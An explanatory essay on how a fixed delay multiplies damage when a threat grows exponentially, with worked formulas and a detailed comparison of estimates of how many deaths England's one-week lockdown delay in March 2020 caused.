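# The cost of each week of delay when a threat grows exponentially

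## How much a fixed delay costs when growth compounds

A quantity grows exponentially when the speed of its growth is proportional to its size. If twice as many people have a virus, they infect twice as many others in a day, and twice as many hijacked computers find new victims twice as fast. Exponential growth can also be slow, as it is for money in a savings account. In ordinary speech, though, the word means little more than "very fast", a confusion that a mathematician writing for The Conversation tried to clear up early in the COVID-19 pandemic. At any constant exponential rate, fast or slow, a quantity takes as long to grow from one to two as from a million to two million.

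As long as a threat keeps doubling at a steady rate, delaying action by a fixed time multiplies the eventual damage by a fixed factor, which is larger the faster the threat doubles. A week's delay multiplies the damage by about five in an epidemic that doubles every three days, but by this calculation it adds only about 3% for something that doubles twice a year. Epidemiologists have used this calculation the most, but it applies equally to computer worms, which can double in seconds, and to AI capability, where estimated doubling times run to months.

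The doubling time, T, is the time a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. Freiberger (2023), in *The doubling time of a disease*, an explainer for the Cambridge mathematics magazine *Plus*, takes a town with 40 cases on Monday and 80 on Thursday: the doubling time is three days, and Sunday should bring 160. The growth rate, r, describes the same process continuously. If a quantity starts at N and grows at rate r per day, then after t days it stands at N × e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. Setting that equal to 2N and solving for the time gives

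T = 0.693 / r

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The growth rate is close to the daily percentage increase but not identical to it, because each day's growth itself grows during the day. Freiberger's example is a rate of 0.33. It looks like 33% a day and a doubling in three days; in fact cases rise by 39% a day and double in 2.1. Below about 0.1 the difference hardly matters.

Another measure of an epidemic's spread is the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. But R compares one generation of infections with the next and, as Plus' *The growth rate of COVID-19* stresses, has no timescale. With an R of 2, new infections double every five days if a generation takes five days, but every fifty days if it takes fifty. Calculating the effect of a week's delay therefore requires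 T or r.

### The delay factor

Let d be the delay: the extra time that passes before an action takes effect, compared with a stated earlier date. During the delay the quantity goes through d/T doublings, so by the time the action bites it is larger by

2^(d/T), or equivalently e^(rd).

The delay factor is the multiple by which a threat grows during a delay. An article in The Conversation estimated that American cases in early March 2020 were doubling every two and a half days or less, and concluded that every eight days of delay meant roughly ten times as many cases and deaths. At a doubling time of two and a half days, eight days is 3.2 doublings, which multiplies cases by 2^3.2, or about 9.2.

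*Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026), a compilation of ten principles that seem to hold across outbreaks, measures delay in generations of infection. An intervention that comes k generations late has to control an outbreak about R^k times larger. Three generations of delay multiply the burden by 3.4 when R is 1.5, by 8 when R is 2 and by 27 when R is 3. The appendix also derives the growth from the standard continuous model of an epidemic, in which a delay of one generation at an R of 2 multiplies infections by 2.7 instead of 2. The figure is higher because some people pass the infection on almost at once, and those early infections compound before the average generation is over. The two versions agree only when R is close to 1, which is a good reason to estimate the doubling time from case counts, where possible, rather than calculate it from R.

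So far the factor describes the size of the outbreak at the moment of action. What people usually care about is the total harm, including what happens afterwards. Say that new cases per day grow at rate r until the action takes effect, reach a peak of P, and then fall at a steady rate s. The cases on the way up add to P/r, the cases on the way down add to P/s, and the total is

P × (1/r + 1/s).

A delay of d multiplies P by e^(rd) and does not change the bracket, so the total rises by the same factor whatever s is. A strict measure, with a large s, results in fewer total cases than a mild one, but a week's delay multiplies both totals by the same number. Steinegger, Granell and colleagues (2023) rely on this result in *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of the first COVID-19 wave in Spain. They note that if the reproduction number is constant at the start,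 the effect of shifting the entire response depends only on the initial doubling time. Delaying the response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

The total above includes cases from before the earlier date, which neither choice could have prevented. Someone deciding today might prefer to count only the harm still to come, and by that count waiting increases the harm by a larger factor. With early action, P/s cases are still to come. With late action, the remaining cases include those that occur during the wait and those in a longer decline afterwards, so the total is e^(rd) + (s/r) × (e^(rd) − 1) times as large. If cases would fall as fast as they rose, a delay of one doubling time triples the remaining harm.

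All this supposes an action strong enough to turn growth into decline. Contreras and colleagues give the condition: the measures must remove at least 1 − 1/R of transmission, which is half when R is 2 and two thirds when R is 3. Measures that fall short only slow the growth, and the wave mostly comes later instead of not coming. For those the sum is different. If action brings the growth rate from r down to r', then each day of delay is a day at r that would otherwise have been a day at r', and the level on any fixed later date rises by

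e^((r − r')d).

*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg et al., 2020) fitted an epidemic model to Germany's reported cases and found three dates in March 2020 when the spread slowed. The daily growth rate fell from about 0.30 to 0.12 around 7 March, when the authorities were cancelling large events, and to 0.02 around 16 March, when schools and many shops closed. It turned negative, at −0.03, only around 24 March, after a ban on most contacts. On those figures, delaying the first step alone by a week would have multiplied later case numbers by e^(0.18 × 7), or about 3.5. Delaying all three steps by a week would have multiplied them by e^(0.30 × 7), or about 8.

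Steinegger and colleagues modelled what would have happened if Spain had locked down on the actual date, 15 March, but without the regional school closures, cancelled events and voluntary staying at home that came before it. Deaths rose from the recorded 27,800 to an estimated 45,400, with an uncertainty range of 37,400 to 58,000, and hospital admissions rose from 107,600 to 182,600. Removing the early response, which had slowed the epidemic but not yet stopped it, therefore multiplied deaths by about 1.6 and admissions by about 1.7.

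The formula doesn't specify which day counts as the day of action when a measure phases in gradually. In the German study, Dehning and colleagues modelled the same reduction in contacts over one, seven or fourteen days. Case numbers came out much alike as long as the change centred on the same date. The midpoint is therefore a fair choice, and it may fall well after the announcement.

### One week at different doubling times

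The table applies the delay factor to a delay of seven days. Its last column gives the share of the damage that acting a week earlier would have avoided, which is 1 − 2^(−7/T).

| Doubling time | Growth rate per day | Damage after a week's delay, as a multiple | Share avoided by acting a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.231 | 5.0 | 80% |
| 7 days | 0.099 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 14 days | 0.050 | 1.41 | 29% |
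| 30 days | 0.023 | 1.18 | 15% |
| 3.6 months | 0.0063 | 1.045 | 4.3% |
| 7 months | 0.0033 | 1.023 | 2.3% |

"Acting a week earlier would have avoided 80% of deaths" and "waiting a week made it five times worse" mean the same thing. If 20 people die with early action and 100 with late action, early action avoids 80% of the 100 deaths, and delay multiplies the 20 by five, an increase of 400%. The finding sounds very different depending on the baseline. Percentages avoided also make large differences look small as they approach 100. An increase from 90% avoided to 95% looks minor, but it means that delay multiplies deaths by twenty instead of ten.

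Specialists can also confuse an increase over the earlier total with a share of the later one. *Mechanics of Pandemics* states in its appendix that a delay of one generation adds 63% to the cases present at the earlier date when R is 2, and 86% when R is 3. The paper's own continuous formula gives increases of 172% and 639%. The 63% and 86% are the shares of the later total that prompt action would have avoided.

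In the same appendix, Contreras and colleagues calculate the extra infections from a delay as the burden already present multiplied by a factor, e^(rd) − 1, that depends only on the length of the wait. The factor is the same for every week of delay, but the burden grows exponentially, so each week adds more infections than the last. If the doubling time is a week and the toll would be 100 with action today, each week of waiting doubles the toll. The first week adds 100, the second adds 200, and the tenth adds 51,200.

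A week lost at the beginning, when there is almost nothing to see, therefore increases the final total by the same factor as a week lost at the height of the alarm. People who look at absolute numbers tend to underestimate the early week because it seems to add so little. The separate delays in a response add up to the total delay, d. *Weekly Incidence Including Delay* (jefftk, 2023), a note on the early detection of new epidemics, points out that there is always a gap between infection and any possible decision, because the signal reflects infections that happened some time ago and the disease has been spreading since. A week of this lag plus a week of deliberation makes d fourteen days. If the threat doubles every three days, each week multiplies it by about 5, so the two weeks multiply it by about 25.

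The delay factor depends only on the ratio of the delay d to the doubling time T, so halving the growth rate reduces it as much as halving the delay. With a doubling time of one week and a delay of two weeks, the factor is 4. Either shortening the delay to one week or lengthening the doubling time to two weeks lowers it to 2, and doing both lowers it to 1.41. This is the argument for taking easy partial measures while a larger decision is pending. The Conversation's 2020 article made a version of it: Americans had lost control of the starting value but could still lengthen the doubling time. The equivalence holds only if the slower growth lasts through the whole delay. If growth slows only halfway through, the reduction in doublings is half as large.

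### Extra time under restrictions

Delay has a second cost, which falls on the people who have to live with the remedy. A peak that is higher by e^(rd) takes longer to come down from. If cases fall at rate s, undoing the extra growth takes

d × r/s

days, on top of the time the decline would have taken anyway. The target does not enter into it. Whether the aim is to bring cases down by a tenth or by 99%, the surcharge for a given delay is the same.

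The ratio r/s is often well above 1, because restrictions severe enough to make an epidemic fall as fast as it rose are hard to sustain. Julia Gog, a mathematical biologist at Cambridge, and Marianne Freiberger worked through a deliberately mild case in Plus' *What's the price for relaxing the rules?*, written when Britain was debating a relaxation before Christmas. They assumed an R of 1.2 under loose rules, which they converted to growth of 0.0302 a day, and an R of 0.9 under tight rules, or decline of 0.0164 a day, which gives a ratio of 1.84. After seven days under the loose rules, it takes about thirteen extra days under the tight ones to get back to the starting level, so the programme finishes about twenty days later than it would have without the relaxation.

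An Australian simulation gives a more dramatic figure. *Modelling transmission and control of the COVID-19 pandemic in Australia* (Chang, Harding and colleagues, 2020) simulated more than 24 million individuals, with ages, households, jobs and commutes drawn from the census. It compared starting strict social distancing when confirmed cases passed 1,000, which in reality happened on 21 March 2020, with starting when they passed 2,000, three days later. Everything else stayed the same, including 90% compliance, isolation of cases, quarantine for their households and closed borders. The team ran each scenario twenty times and recorded the day active cases dropped below each of a series of low levels, from 50 down to 30.

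The three-day delay doubled the number of people ill at once and raised total cases from about 5,000 to about 9,000. Reported cases in Australia had been doubling every three days, so this is roughly the increase the delay factor predicts. Reversing that one doubling added 23.56 days on average to the time needed to bring the outbreak under control.

Chang and colleagues describe the whole gap as added time under restrictions. Their table counts days from the start of the simulation, though, so the figure seems to include the three days of delay, which would leave about twenty. If it took twenty days to undo one doubling, the formula gives a halving time of about twenty days. The late stages of the runs are roughly consistent with this. Active cases took 14 days to fall from 50 to 30 in the early scenario and 10 days in the late one, which correspond to halving times of 19 and 13 days. The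 standard deviation of the gap was 11 days, nearly half the average. With a few dozen cases left in a country of 24 million, when the last chains of infection die out depends a good deal on chance, so the decimal places in the results aren't reliable.

A stricter lockdown reduces the extra time that a delay adds, because s is larger. *Low case numbers enable long-term stable pandemic control without lockdowns* (2020), a simulation study of test-and-trace systems, shows how both delay and strictness affect a lockdown's length. It measures delay from the moment when infections exceed what contact tracers can handle. A lockdown that begins right after that moment needs, in principle, only a few days to bring cases back within the tracers' capacity. One that begins weeks later has to last longer, but less so if it is stricter.

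### When there is a threshold

The tracers' capacity and hospital capacity are both thresholds, levels of the growing quantity beyond which the harm changes in kind or can no longer be undone. Contreras and colleagues observe that when a disease puts many of its victims in intensive care, hospitals run out of room while only a small part of the population is ill, so that threshold may be close from the start.

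If a threat is k doublings below the threshold and its doubling time is T, the time left is k × T. A threat at a thousandth of the threshold has about ten doublings to go. That takes thirty days at a doubling time of three days, ten weeks at a week, three years at 3.6 months and nearly six years at 7 months. A government that needs forty days to detect the threat, decide on a response and carry it out has a month to spare when the doubling time is a week. When the doubling time is three days, it finishes ten days too late, and no delay factor describes the loss because the outcome it wanted is no longer possible.

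Better detection gains less time when growth is fast. Detecting a threat at a tenth of the size gives 3.3 doublings of extra warning, whatever the doubling time. That is a year if the threat doubles every 3.6 months, but only ten days if it doubles every three days. Any further gain has to come from a quicker response or slower growth.

In the bottom rows of the table, too, the figures assume no threshold. The 4.5% increase in damage from a week's delay at a doubling time of 3.6 months applies if damage rises smoothly with size. If the damage comes from crossing a threshold, nearly all of the weeks of delay are harmless except the one in which the crossing happens, and often nobody knows which week that is. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten doublings, the chance of crossing it in a particular week is about 23% at a doubling time of three days and 0.6% at 3.6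 months. This risk also depends on the ratio of delay to doubling time, and whether 0.6% is small depends on how much damage crossing the threshold would do.

### From a reported percentage to a doubling time

Studies of delay usually report a percentage or a multiple, over different periods and for different places. To compare them, it helps to turn each result into an implied doubling time, the doubling time that would produce the reported factor if growth had been steady. If F is the factor, then

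T = 0.693 × d / ln F.

If a study reports the share, p, that earlier action would have avoided, the factor is 1/(1 − p). If it reports the increase from acting later, the factor is 1 plus that increase. For example, if acting one week earlier would have prevented 66% of cases, the factor is 2.9 and the implied doubling time is 4.5 days. If growth was steady, acting two weeks earlier should have prevented 88% of cases and three weeks earlier 96%, so readers can check the assumption of steady growth when a study reports results for several dates.

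In the Australian simulation, a three-day delay raised cases from 5,000 to 9,000, a factor of 1.8, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 days. Chang and colleagues report average growth of 0.20 a day for the first three weeks of that March, which gives the same doubling time (0.693/0.20 = 3.5). The German figures match less closely. Dehning and colleagues found that moving a strong intervention by five days changed total cases more than threefold, which implies a doubling time of at most 3.2 days. Their estimate of the early growth rate, a little under 0.3 a day, implies a doubling time of about 2.4 days.

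When the implied doubling time differs from the observed one, the most likely reason is that the study measured something other than the total from a complete response. In the Plus example, a week's delay raises total cases over the six weeks from the decision by 34%, which implies a doubling time of 17 days, although cases under the loose rules doubled only every 23 days. The delay looks worse because the count leaves out all cases before the decision. Ending the count early can make delay look less harmful. In the same example, once the delay exceeds about thirty days, each extra day adds fewer cases than the last because the count is about to end.

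The formula rests on four assumptions, one of which is that growth stays steady throughout the delay. This is doubtful wherever people respond to the threat. Steinegger and colleagues found that travel in Spain fell before the lockdown, and fell most in the provinces with the most cases. If the government had waited another week, more people would have fallen ill and more of their neighbours would have chosen to stay at home, so the formula can overstate the cost of delay. Contreras and colleagues warn that because behaviour changes in this way, a model fitted under one set of behaviour can mislead about another. The formula can also understate the cost. This happens if it uses today's doubling time, T, and the doubling time shrinks during the delay, as some people expect of AI capability.

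The action also has to work equally well on both dates. If it would have failed on both, the delay did no harm. Damage has to be proportional to the size of the outbreak, which stops being true when hospitals fill and the same illness kills a larger share of those who have it. Many people must also still be uninfected. Once a substantial part of the population has had the disease, growth slows even without intervention, and further delay can add no more than the harm that has not yet happened.

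## England in March 2020: the estimates for locking down a week earlier

On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to keep their distance from others, and asked whole households to stay at home if one member had symptoms. On 23 March it announced a lockdown with legal force. People have argued ever since about how many more people died because of that week's delay. If the epidemic was doubling every three or four days, the delay factor for the entire response is between 3.4 and 5. The two best-documented estimates for England are 1.9 and 3.9. They are difficult to compare, largely because it is hard to work out what each research team moved a week earlier.

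### How fast the epidemic was growing

Until 20 March the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) thought that cases were doubling every five to six days. Estimates of that length came mostly from early Chinese data. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, fitted exponential curves to the first days of the outbreak in many European countries and found doubling times of 2.2 to 4.3 days, with an average of just under three. Growth in testing can make confirmed cases rise faster than infections, so they also looked at Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which doubled every two to three days. They took the result to SAGE's modelling subgroup on 20 March, where Public Health England had independently estimated three days, and SAGE quickly revised its figure. Shortening the doubling time from five and a half days to three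 raises the delay factor for a week from 2.4 to 5.

Neil Ferguson, whose team at Imperial College London did much of the modelling for the government, thought a doubling time of three days was a little too short. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), written for the public inquiry into the pandemic, he points out that reported British cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, a doubling every 3.1 days, but that testing was expanding rapidly that week. Hospital diagnoses were a steadier measure. They rose from 2,836 new patients in the week from 16 March to 9,117 the week after, a doubling every 4.2 days. His overall range is 3.7 to 4.2 days, which means a week's delay multiplies the damage by 3.2 to 3.7.

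Pellis and colleagues also found a lag between a measure and its visible effect. An infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and, in Britain, about five more to reach hospital. From 13 March the authorities tested people with symptoms only if they needed hospital treatment, so a fall in infections would take at least nine days to show up in case numbers. At the European pace, cases would double three times in nine days, an eightfold rise. After the government's first national measure, the advice of 13 March that people with symptoms should isolate themselves, British cases kept growing at the same rate for nine days and rose about eightfold before growth began to slow.

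This lag does not raise the delay factor by itself, because it applies whichever day a measure starts. But it adds to the delay when a government waits to see whether one measure has worked before adopting the next. Nobody could have seen the effect of the 16 March advice in the case numbers before about 25 March. Pellis and colleagues told the modelling subgroup on 23 March that, even with immediate action, hospitals would probably exceed the limits the health service had set. The government announced the lockdown the same day, without knowing what the earlier measures had achieved.

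Poor surveillance had already caused delay. The detailed case records that modellers had on 11 March listed 16 hospital patients whose infections had no link to travel. Ten days later, English hospitals reported 2,156 COVID-19 patients. Even if the number had doubled every three days, 16 patients would have grown to only about 160. Ferguson concludes that the earlier records missed more than 90% of hospital cases, and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than it looked.

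### The Imperial College estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), a study by the Imperial group, including Ferguson. Its model tracks people of different ages as they catch the virus, become infectious and recover or die. It treats care homes separately from the wider community and follows the seriously ill through general wards and intensive care. The team fitted the model to each of England's seven health service regions, using daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results, social contact surveys and antibody surveys of blood donors. They took the lengths of stay and the chances of dying from the records of 17,702 hospital patients.

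The fitted model gave 48,600 deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. When Knock and colleagues moved the lockdown one week earlier in the model, deaths fell to 25,600 (uncertainty range 15,900 to 38,400). Moving it one week later raised deaths to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700).

The lockdown's end date mattered much less. Keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented an estimated 8,300 deaths by 2 December, about a third as many as locking down a week earlier. Lifting it two weeks sooner would have added an estimated 9,400, though the range for that figure includes zero. Infections were falling slowly by May, and two weeks more or less of that decline cannot change the total as much as a week of rapid growth.

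Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer infections in spring would have left fewer people immune in autumn. During the second national lockdown, in November, the reproduction number was about 0.88. They estimate that without immunity from the first wave, the same level of contact would have produced 1.05, and the epidemic would have kept growing. They add that the government could have avoided the larger wave by bringing the autumn measures forward as well. Otherwise, deaths in that wave could have offset some of the 23,000 avoided by July.

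### An estimate from case counts alone

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, wanted to avoid assumptions about reproduction numbers or how long people stay infectious. When growth is exponential, a plot of each day's new cases against the running total is a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. A measure that slows the epidemic changes the slope. The team searched for the two dates when the slope changed in England, counting only cases found by testing hospital patients and health and care workers, because the rules for those tests had stayed fairly stable.

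The best-fitting dates were between 20 and 23 March for the first change and between 3 and 7 April for the second. Cases grew by about 21% a day before the first change, grew by about 6% a day between the two, and fell by about 4% a day after the second. Arnold and colleagues attributed the first change to the voluntary measures and the second to the lockdown. They then simulated the epidemic 100,000 times with both changes a week earlier, and again with both two weeks earlier.

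The team estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases up to 1 June by 74%, from about 158,000 to 41,000. Locking down two weeks earlier would have reduced them by 93%. They then applied England's recorded ratio of deaths to confirmed cases, which gave about 34,000 fewer deaths for the one-week change, 21,000 of them in hospitals. They trust the hospital figure more because care homes had, in effect, a separate epidemic, caused partly by the lack of protective equipment and the transfer of patients from hospitals. An earlier lockdown would have done less to limit that epidemic.

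The voluntary measures may not have caused the first change. If infections take nine or ten days to appear as hospital cases, a slowdown in cases around 21 March reflects a slowdown in infections around 12 March, several days before those measures. People may have begun to keep away from each other before the government asked them to, or the advice to isolate with symptoms may have had some effect. Changes in testing in the middle of March could also have slowed the growth in recorded cases. To the extent that people slowed the epidemic of their own accord, government advice a week earlier would not have brought that slowdown forward by a week, and the estimate of 74% is too high.

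### Why the two estimates differ

The table converts each result into a factor and an implied doubling time.

| Estimate | Change in timing | Factor | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues, cases | One week earlier | 3.9 | 3.6 days |
| Arnold and colleagues, cases | Two weeks earlier | 15.1 | 3.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues, deaths | One week earlier | 1.9 | 7.6 days |
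| Knock and colleagues, deaths | One week later | 2.7 | 4.8 days |

The first two rows match the delay factor. Cases growing at 21% a day multiply by 3.8 in seven days, and moving every measure a week earlier removes exactly seven days of that growth. The simulation assumes steady growth before the first change, so the agreement between the one-week and two-week results does not independently confirm the delay factor.

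The third row is puzzling. The Imperial team may have moved only the lockdown and left the voluntary measures where they were. Growth had already slowed by the week of 16 March, so an earlier lockdown would have replaced a week of slow growth rather than fast growth. In his witness statement, Ferguson describes the calculation as moving the lockdown from 23 March to 16 March. Moving only the second change in the growth rates that Arnold and colleagues estimated lowers total cases by roughly a third to two fifths, a factor of between 1.5 and 1.75, which is reasonably close to 1.9.

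But this explanation appears to be wrong. The paper does not specify what happened to the voluntary measures in the alternative scenario, and Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation later asked Ferguson about it. He answered that the team had moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, according to the regulator's letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*.

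If so, the Imperial estimate of the reduction in deaths is surprisingly low. At Ferguson's own doubling times of 3.7 to 4.2 days, moving the entire response a week earlier should have reduced the first wave to between 13,000 and 15,000 deaths, just below the published range.

Care homes probably account for part of the gap. They contributed 28% of the first wave's deaths, and in the Imperial model the virus went on spreading inside them after infections in the community had begun to fall. Once an outbreak had started in a home, reducing the number of visits made little difference. Arnold and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that deaths in care homes would fall in proportion to cases. If an earlier lockdown had prevented no care home deaths and cut all other deaths by a factor of 3.9, total deaths would have fallen by a factor of only 2.1. The real effect of care homes must be smaller than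 in this extreme case, since fewer infections in the community would have meant fewer homes with an outbreak.

Ferguson instead writes that the reduction was only 48% because the autumn wave grew slightly faster in the scenario with an earlier lockdown. That would make sense for deaths up to the end of November, the period he gives for the 48%, but it cannot explain the figure in the paper, which stops on 1 July. The group that produced this number, the most quoted on the timing of the English lockdown, has thus given two descriptions of what was moved earlier and two end dates.

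Other estimates from the time are closer to the higher figure. Arnold and colleagues cite Dagpunar, who estimated that acting a week earlier would have reduced British deaths by 72%, or about 28,000, and Dropkin, who estimated a reduction of about 30,000. A 72% reduction implies a doubling time of 3.8 days. Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in June 2020 that an earlier response might have halved the number of deaths. He has since called that statement deliberately conservative, given a doubling time of around four days.

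### Why a week later costs more than a week earlier saves

In the Imperial model, locking down a week later adds 84,200 deaths, while locking down a week earlier prevents 23,000. Most of this difference comes from compounding, because each week of delay adds more deaths than the last. A two-week delay raises deaths from 25,600 in the earliest scenario to 132,800 in the latest, an average factor of 2.3 a week. If each week of delay had multiplied deaths by that factor, locking down a week later would have added 62,000 deaths and locking down a week earlier would have prevented 27,000.

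The rest of the asymmetry comes from the unequal factors, 1.9 for the first week and 2.7 for the second. In an epidemic that was already slowing down, one would expect the first factor to be larger. The difference may not mean much, because a factor of 2.3 in both directions gives 21,000 deaths for the earlier date and 111,000 for the later one, both well inside the published ranges.

The regional results are easier to interpret. A further week's delay would have raised deaths by 117% in London and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire. These increases imply doubling times of 6.3 and 3.9 days, although Knock and colleagues stress that the uncertainty is very large. London's epidemic began about two weeks earlier than in most of the country, and about 22% of Londoners had been infected by the end of the study. Another week of growth there would have begun to slow because fewer people were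 left to infect. In the north, nearly everyone was still uninfected, and the implied doubling time is almost exactly the one Ferguson estimated from hospital data.

### Time spent in lockdown

England spent 69 days in full lockdown before the government eased several important restrictions on 1 June. By then, confirmed cases had fallen to 636 a day in the model used by Arnold and colleagues. They calculated that reaching the same level would have taken 35 days if every measure had come a week earlier. If the measures had come two weeks earlier, cases in the model would never have exceeded 636 a day.

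The duration formula, which multiplies the delay by the ratio of the growth rate to the rate of decline, gives nearly the same result as the simulation. Growth of 21% a day is a continuous rate of 0.19, and a fall of 4% a day is a continuous rate of 0.041. The ratio is about 4.7, so seven days of delay should add 33 days of lockdown, compared with 34 in the simulation.

The match is partly luck, because the 4% is rounded. In the five best-fitting versions of the model, cases fall by between 3.1% and 3.5% a day, and the formula then gives 40 to 44 extra days. When cases fall slowly, a small change in the rate makes a large difference to how long the decline takes, so the formula can estimate the rough size of the effect but not the number of days. At any of these rates, a week's delay added at least a month of restrictions.

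### From an estimate to an official finding

The Imperial figure became an official finding on 20 November 2025. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the government should have locked down a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July in England alone. She also concluded that the lockdown might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if the advisory measures had come sooner. She rejected the criticism that the government was wrong to lock down on 23 March, finding that by then it had no acceptable alternative.

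The Inquiry expressed more certainty about the 23,000 figure in some places than in others. The main report, which runs to 800 pages, called it an estimate of what an earlier lockdown "could have" achieved. Hallett said in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* that the evidence "suggests" a 48% reduction in deaths. The executive summary, which far more people will have read, said that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" by that amount. News coverage left out the uncertainty. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the report said that the delay had led to 23,000 more deaths.

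With total deaths for the actual lockdown date fixed at 48,600, the range Knock and colleagues published for the earlier lockdown corresponds to 10,200 to 32,700 deaths avoided, or 21% to 67%. That range covers only the uncertainty within one model. The gap between the two English studies shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of model.

After someone contacted it about the executive summary, the Office for Statistics Regulation raised two objections, but said it was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions about timing. It objected that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48% and could mislead the public. It also objected that the summary presented the 23,000 as the effect of an earlier mandatory lockdown, when according to Ferguson it was the effect of introducing both the lockdown and the voluntary measures earlier.

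In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded the first point, accepting that "established" was too definitive. He said the Inquiry had since introduced stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries. On the second point, he replied that the paper had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary measures, that Ferguson's later confirmation did not change the position, and that Hallett's finding rested on all the evidence before her, not on a single model.

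This is a fair defence of the Inquiry's conduct, particularly as Ferguson's witness statement had described the calculation as moving the lockdown. But the second objection matters more for working out how many deaths the week's delay caused. The Inquiry's sentence is about the choice ministers faced on 16 March between ordering a lockdown that day and beginning with advice. The 23,000 estimate assumes that the advice went out on 9 March and the lockdown followed on 16 March, an option ministers no longer had when they met on 16 March. A lockdown that day without a week of advice before it would have saved fewer lives than the model estimates for moving both measures, and Knock and colleagues did not publish an estimate of how many.

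### Were infections already falling?

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, has argued since May 2020 that infections in England were declining before the lockdown began. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) make the case most fully in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*. They dispute that only a lockdown could have turned the first wave around, without denying that lockdowns reduce transmission.

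Part of their argument is that the sequence of rising numbers, lockdown and falling numbers will appear in country after country whether or not the lockdown caused the fall. Governments treat a full lockdown as a last resort, so they impose it only after trying everything else, when cases and deaths are still rising, and cases and deaths must eventually fall. The lag that Pellis and colleagues measured supports this point, because the rising case numbers on 23 March reflected infections from the middle of the month, before or just as the voluntary measures began.

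Wood and colleagues estimate past infections from deaths. Hospital studies show that the time from infection to death is typically about 23 days but varies widely. Using this range of times, the method finds the smooth curve of daily infections that best reproduces the number of deaths recorded on each day. For England, the curve peaks before the lockdown, and the reproduction number is clearly below 1 when the lockdown starts.

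A method that assumes smoothness could blur a sudden collapse in infections and so place the peak too early. Wood tested it on simulated epidemics that surged until a lockdown and then collapsed, and reports that the estimated timing remained accurate. The curve also agrees with a separate source, REACT-2, a large survey of antibodies in a random sample of the English population. It asked people who tested positive when their symptoms had started. Subtracting the 5.8 days that symptoms take to appear gives a peak in infections slightly earlier than the curve's. The survey relies on people's memories, and some of them probably mistook an ordinary cold for COVID-19, but Wood and colleagues calculate that such mistakes were too few to account for the decline.

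They also applied the method to nine other European countries. Infections peaked at the start of lockdown only for Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the other waves, infections peaked earlier or declined without a full lockdown, as in Sweden. Countries that locked down tended to have narrower waves that subsided faster.

This conflicts with the Imperial model, in which infections rise until the eve of the lockdown. Wood and colleagues attribute the conflict to how that model represents transmission, as a series of straight lines that can change direction only on 12 dates when government policy changed. They expect transmission to drop sharply among people at home when a lockdown begins, so that a growing share of the remaining infections is among key workers, who still meet others. The average reproduction number should then dip and partly recover. A model that cannot reproduce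 this pattern has to fit the deaths in some other way, and may put the peak in infections too late. When Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a flexible curve, its estimated infections fell before the lockdown. They also reset several of its biological constants to the values in the literature that the Imperial team had cited, so the flexible curve may not account for all of the change.

Other evidence suggests that infections peaked after the lockdown began. In the analysis by Arnold and colleagues, confirmed cases kept growing by about 6% a day until the first week of April. If nine or ten days passed between infection and test, infections were still rising slowly until some time between 24 and 29 March. Wood and colleagues distrust case counts for dating the peak, because they rise with the number of tests, and Britain's testing capacity had grown from 1,500 a day on 11 March to more than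 6,000 on 20 March. The large rise in hospital admissions in the week from 23 March reflects infections from roughly 14 to 20 March, so it is compatible with a peak either just before or just after the lockdown.

Knock and colleagues argue that only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number below 1 in England, and cite two other British studies that agree. Ferguson is less certain, writing that nobody will ever know whether a more voluntary approach could have stopped the first wave in Britain. He notes that people in Sweden, without an order to stay at home, reduced their contacts almost as much as people in neighbouring Denmark, but the reproduction number took longer to fall below 1 in Sweden.

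The two sides also disagree about what Sweden's first wave shows about the models. Wood and colleagues point to an Imperial report from early 2020 that estimated about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden with social distancing but no full lockdown, when the country had fewer than 6,000. They regard this as the only test in the first wave of whether the models could predict an epidemic without a lockdown. Ferguson rejects a similar criticism. He says the report modelled different reductions in contact and never mentioned lockdowns, and that the Swedes reduced contact enough to fit the scenario in which the epidemic shrinks. This answers the charge that the forecast failed, but it also means accepting that people can reduce contact that much without a legal order.

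### What the week cost on each view

If the Imperial team is right that infections were rising until 23 March, locking down a week later would have greatly increased deaths. The team's estimate is an increase of 173%, although that scenario may also have delayed the voluntary measures. If Wood is right that infections were already falling, a further week would have added far fewer deaths, as long as people had kept to the voluntary measures. If, for example, infections were falling by 1% a day and the lockdown made them fall by 4% a day, starting it a week later would have raised infections on any later date by about 23%.

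The two views differ less about the week before 23 March. On both, infections were still rising on 16 March, so an immediate lockdown would have saved lives even if infections were going to peak a few days later. If infections double every four days, three more days of growth raise the daily number by two thirds. On Wood's view, the lockdown would have saved fewer lives, because growth was about to end without it, and the closer the peak was to 16 March, the fewer it would have saved.

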